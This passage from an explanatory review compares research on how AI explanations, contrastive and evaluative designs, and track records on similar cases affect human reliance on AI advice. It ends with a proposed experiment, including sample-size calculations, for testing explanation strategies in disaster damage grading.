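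Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared four common explanation methods on two tasks: predicting whether a defendant would reoffend and what kind of forest covers a piece of land. They tested whether the explanations improved people's understanding of the model, made them aware of its uncertainty and helped them trust it to the right degree. On tasks people knew little about, many of the methods did none of these. According to the later bird study, feature-based explanations did help people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones, while example-based ones did not. A lay person has some idea of whether earlier offences should count heavily against a defendant, but probably has no view on how much soil or elevation should count towards a type of forest.

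Feature-based explanations suit readers who know which features should matter. Example-based explanations suit readers who can compare cases by eye, as long as each example shows what the AI predicted and what turned out to be true.

### Contrasting the AI's answer with a likely human one

Most explanations give reasons for the AI's answer without addressing the answer the reader already had in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built a system that predicts the reader's answer and explains why the AI's is better. One model recommends an option, and a second, trained on lay people's choices, predicts what most people would pick. The software finds where the two options differ, and a language model describes the difference.

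In the experiment, people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. The AI recommended pilates for one character, Natalie, who was 62 and wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. A one-sided explanation covered its intensity, its benefits and her preference for indoor group activities. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which may build muscle better, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

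The 628 participants answered five questions alone, then fourteen in one of the conditions, then five more alone. The AI was right on ten of the fourteen. The table leaves out a fifth group, which saw a contrast with a randomly chosen exercise.

| | Right with the AI | Copied wrong advice | Right afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
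| Contrast with a likely answer | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People learned more from an explanation that contrasted the AI's answer with a likely answer than from a one-sided explanation, averaging 0.4 more correct answers on a five-question test taken immediately afterwards (p = 0.02). It is less certain that they learned more than people without AI, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% only from the groups with AI.

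Contrast did not reduce over-reliance in the experiment, but it had little chance to, because whenever the AI's recommendation was wrong, the alternative in the contrast was also wrong, and usually worse. The result might be different for damage grades. If the AI wrongly grades damage as "major" and most people would say "minor", the contrast shows the analyst the right answer, although the explanation still gives reasons against it.

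Contrasting the AI's answer with the person's own answer taught people no more than contrasting it with a predicted answer, and it left them feeling less competent and less free to choose, even though the contrast should be better when the system doesn't have to guess. Contrast with a predicted answer therefore looks most useful for trainees, who will later have to do the task alone. Buçinca and colleagues suggest showing it when the AI is confident.

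### Showing what people find relevant

In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to stop attribution methods from highlighting words that people would ignore, such as "this" and "to". They asked people which words mattered for judging whether a film review was positive, trained a model to predict those answers for new reviews, and greyed out the highlights it predicted people would call irrelevant.

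In their second study, a panel of earlier participants supplied the judgements. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so the first row below follows from the published figures.

| | All highlights | Selected highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Followed wrong advice | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Final answer right | 74.6% | 81.8% |

People rejected more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. Explanations are meant to have this effect, but few experiments have found it. The likely reason is that irrelevant words had been making wrong answers seem better supported than they were. On reviews the AI misjudged, selection raised the share of highlighted words that supported the true answer from 35.9% to 43.5%.

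Each group had only about 40 people, and nobody saw the AI's answer without highlights, so selected highlights may have been better than cluttered ones but no better than none. In the first study, which had 118 participants, selection did not significantly improve decisions. The participants who saw selected highlights had supplied their own judgements. They found the task more mentally demanding but rated the AI as more useful. People who had to write down relevant words produced 11 different words on average, compared with 52 for people who ticked or rejected the AI's highlights.

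Selection also makes the explanation less faithful. The model used "this" and "to", and fading them makes the model look more sensible than it is. This may be acceptable for someone judging a single review, but not for a developer deciding whether to release the model. The method also assumes that the panel knows what matters. Almost anyone can tell which words make a review positive, but a lay panel might fade out the debris beside a house, even though a disaster analyst would look at that debris first.

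### Making people decide first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's advice, an approach psychologists call cognitive forcing. People had to either give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to request it. These designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing an explanation alongside the advice.

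However, people liked these designs least and trusted the AI less. Miller notes in a later paper that overall performance did not improve significantly. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, so they may be least useful to the people who most need help.

Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own answers. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of radiologists in which experts who answered first made less use of the AI's advice, even when it was more accurate than they were. Whether deciding first protects people from copying wrong advice may also depend on the explanation that follows. In the exercise experiment, people who answered first and then read why their answer was inferior copied wrong advice as often as everyone else. Buçinca and colleagues think an explanation aimed at the person's own answer was persuasive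 enough to cancel the benefit of answering first.

In an experiment reported in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), people under time pressure answered faster, and with similar accuracy, when they saw the recommendation before deciding. Deciding before seeing the recommendation makes most sense when the reader is capable and has time, and accepting a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

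### Evidence for each option, with no recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that the recommendation itself is the problem because it focuses decision-makers on one answer, which the explanation then justifies. He proposes "evaluative AI", which lets decision-makers choose an option to consider and gives them the evidence for and against it. Contrastive explanations present only the case for the AI's choice.

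Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible conditions to three, and the doctor picks one to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma. The tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the lesion's asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can then examine the other two. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working version that takes images and gives evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

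In a study by Jenny Rudolph that Miller draws on, the trainee anaesthetists who did best settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

One way to compute such evidence is the weight of evidence, which Le and colleagues used in the first controlled test of the proposal. For an option h and an observed sign x, it is

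log [ P(x if h is true) / P(x if h is false) ].

Suppose water surrounds 60% of houses with major damage and 15% of other houses. Seeing water then multiplies the odds of major damage by four, so its weight is log 4, or about 1.4. If a second sign is half as common with major damage as without it, its weight is log 0.5, or about −0.7. The weights add up to 0.7, so together the two signs double the odds. Adding weights is valid only if the signs are independent within each group of houses. Water and mud usually occur together, so counting both would exaggerate the evidence for a flood-related grade.

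Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether each of twelve houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of them. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for it, another saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices but no answer.

| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden answer | Evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
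| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with it when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score penalises people for being confident in wrong answers and unsure of right ones. People who were shown evidence for every option had the best score and did not take significantly longer.

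Whether hiding the recommendation helps depends on how often the model is wrong. People who saw evidence for every option agreed with the model's wrong answers 20.6 percentage points less often than people who saw the recommendation, but they rejected its right answers 6.6 points more often. Even if everyone who avoided the model's wrong answer had found the right one, hiding the recommendation would produce more right answers only if the model was wrong at least 24% of the time. The true threshold is higher, because people chose among three prices and some of them must have picked the other wrong price.

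Hiding the recommendation can't protect people from misleading evidence when the evidence favours the same answer. In a follow-up in which people explained their choices, all the evidence for one house favoured a medium price, but the true price was high. Every participant who saw the evidence for all three prices chose "medium".

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tested the idea on 290 people, who judged whether a set of sixteen words contained a given theme. The AI was right 70% of the time. Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between designs, but people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation. If the gap were the same for each house in damage grading, an analyst exploring the evidence would need about five and a half extra hours to grade 1,000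 houses.

Benk and Miller also measured how much evidence people required before they accepted a theme. Let H be the share of real themes a person accepts, F the share of false ones she accepts, and Z the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), and threshold c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)].

Sensitivity is how well a decision-maker tells real themes from false ones. The threshold is zero when she is equally likely to accept a false theme or reject a real one, and positive when she needs strong evidence to accept a theme. Compared with having no AI, a recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not statistically significant.

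A lower threshold isn't always worse, although Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias. In their model, the threshold without AI was 1.16, which is very strict. Someone who accepts 50% of real themes and 10% of false ones has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.28 and a threshold (c) of 0.64. If the threshold falls by 0.34 and sensitivity stays the same, she accepts about 63% of real themes and 17% of false ones, and her accuracy rises from 70% to 73% when half the themes are real. The shift would matter more to a forensic analyst, because a false match may send an innocent person to court. The difference between the two designs without explanations is small (0.10, with a standard error of 0.06 on each estimate).

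Mastrianni and colleagues tested a related design on 35 emergency care providers, who decided whether injured children in twelve simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The display summarised each patient's information as it came in, but did not sort it into evidence for and against each treatment. The recommendations were right three-quarters of the time.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a right decision | 95% interval |
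|---|---|---|
| Summary vs no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Summary and recommendation vs no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Summary and recommendation vs summary | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the second result is significant, and the recommendation may have contributed less to it than the table suggests. The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, after many people had already answered. Final answers given before that point were right 64% of the time in the group with recommendations and 55% in the group with the summary alone, although both groups had seen the same display until then. Some of this gap arises because the early answers exclude wrong ones that people corrected after seeing the recommendation, but chance or easier cases probably contributed too.

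Miller expects evaluative AI to suit infrequent decisions with serious consequences, made by someone who is accountable and has time to explore. He also expects it to take more effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) agrees, and adds that people may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. When Miller asked the audience at a talk to choose between a friend who tells you what to do and one who only criticises your ideas, three of more than a hundred people chose the first. The low ratings for cognitive forcing suggest that people may feel differently once they have to do the extra work.

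### Leaving the explanation out

The simplest alternative is to show the advice alone. In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, people could to some extent tell right predictions from wrong ones, and explanations did not significantly change how well they did. A designer who leaves out the explanation may therefore lose little, and can use the space for something that helps people judge the advice.

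*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study of 272 people that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Describing its performance on earlier cases similar to the current one improved decisions, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. In those cases a confidence score would have misled people, while a poor record on similar cases gave them a reason to doubt the answer. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions. That figure is the same for every case, so it can't show which answers to doubt. Participants didn't report understanding the system any better, so a questionnaire about understanding would not have detected the benefit.

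Such a record can help an analyst decide when to follow the AI. Suppose an AI grades 100 houses and is right on 54 of the 60 damaged by wind and 26 of the 40 damaged by floods, or 80 in all. The analyst is right about 70% of the time on both kinds. If she knows only the AI's overall accuracy, she does best by copying every grade, which gets 80 right. If she also knows its accuracy on each kind, she can follow the AI on wind damage and use her own judgment on flood damage, which gets about 82 right (54 + 28).

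Showing the AI's record on similar past cases takes almost no reading time and involves no claim about how the model reached its answer. But it requires cases whose outcomes are known, and there may be few of them. If the AI was right on 7 of 10 similar houses, its true accuracy on such houses could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The software also has to define similarity so that the AI's error rate is about the same across similar cases, and a new type of disaster has no record. A record suits frequent, repetitive decisions with reliable feedback, where a hospital or relief agency can keep updating it.

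### A test for damage grading

None of these experiments shows which explanation strategy an analyst should see. The 2023 study of damage grading couldn't show this either, because it paired each strategy with a different house. A better test would use the same houses for every strategy.

Suppose the researchers choose 48 pairs of photographs and, for each pair, the right damage grade and one plausible wrong grade, such as the one a real damage model most often confuses with it. A language model writes four explanations for each grade: a causal story, a before-and-after comparison, an estimate of the extent of damage, and a description of the whole scene. Editors check that each text uses only one strategy and that the four are about equally long and fluent. All four appear with the same mark on the photograph, so differences in the marks can't influence the result.

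Researchers then assign people at random to five groups. One sees the AI's grade alone, and each of the others sees the grade with one kind of explanation. Every participant judges 24 of the 48 houses, six of them with wrong grades. The selection varies from person to person so that each house appears equally often in each group and has a wrong grade equally often. This helps avoid a problem Lai and colleagues found in their first study, where everyone saw the same 20 reviews and mistakes were concentrated in two of them.

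A smaller sixth group grades the houses without AI, which shows how many people would have chosen the wrong grade anyway. Participants should earn a bonus for accuracy. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 papers on human-AI decisions. Of the 88 that described their payments, 41 mentioned only a basic payment.

The main outcome is how often people accept a wrong grade. Suppose 40% do so with the grade alone, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 30%. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is

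n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 353.

The 0.24 is 0.4 × 0.6, the variance of a yes-or-no decision with a 40% chance of "yes", and the 0.21 is 0.3 × 0.7, the variance at 30%. The difference between the shares of "yes" in two groups of n decisions therefore has a standard error of √(0.45/n). A difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance that the observed difference exceeds that threshold, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, and 2.80² is 7.84. The 0.01 is the square of the ten-point difference. Because the difference is squared, smaller effects take many more decisions to detect, and a fall from 40% to 35% would take about 1,470 per group.

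The formula assumes that every decision comes from a different person. Here each participant makes six decisions on wrong grades, and these will resemble one another. Someone who trusts the AI may accept all six, which tells the researchers little more than her first decision did. If m is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between them, the required number grows by a factor of

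1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

If each person makes six decisions and the correlation between them is 0.2, the factor is 2, so each group needs 706 decisions, or 118 people. In the emergency-care experiment, which collected 816 decisions from 35 people, differences between participants explained none of the variation in accuracy, so collecting several decisions from each person reduced precision little. Assuming the same here would be risky, because willingness to accept advice probably depends more on the person than accuracy does.

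Rounding up to 120 people per group gives 600 for the five groups with AI, which is enough for one comparison chosen in advance. Testing all four strategies against the grade alone, with a strict correction for four tests, raises the 353 to about 502 and the total to 840 people. The analysis also has to allow for differences between houses, since a strategy may help with burnt roofs but not with collapsed walls.

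The 2023 study had 15 people for each combination of strategy and scenario, so a fall in acceptance from 40% to 30% would mean only one or two fewer people accepting. In a simple comparison of final answers, a real fall of that size would reach significance only about 9% of the time, and acceptance would have to fall to around 3% for an 80% chance of detection. In the proposed test, 120 people making six decisions each on wrong grades would also give 15 such decisions per house in each group, but for 48 houses instead of one.

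How often people accept correct grades also matters, and each group would make 2,160 decisions about those. A strategy passes the test only if people accept fewer wrong grades without rejecting so many more correct ones that their decisions would be worse overall, given the AI's error rate in real use.
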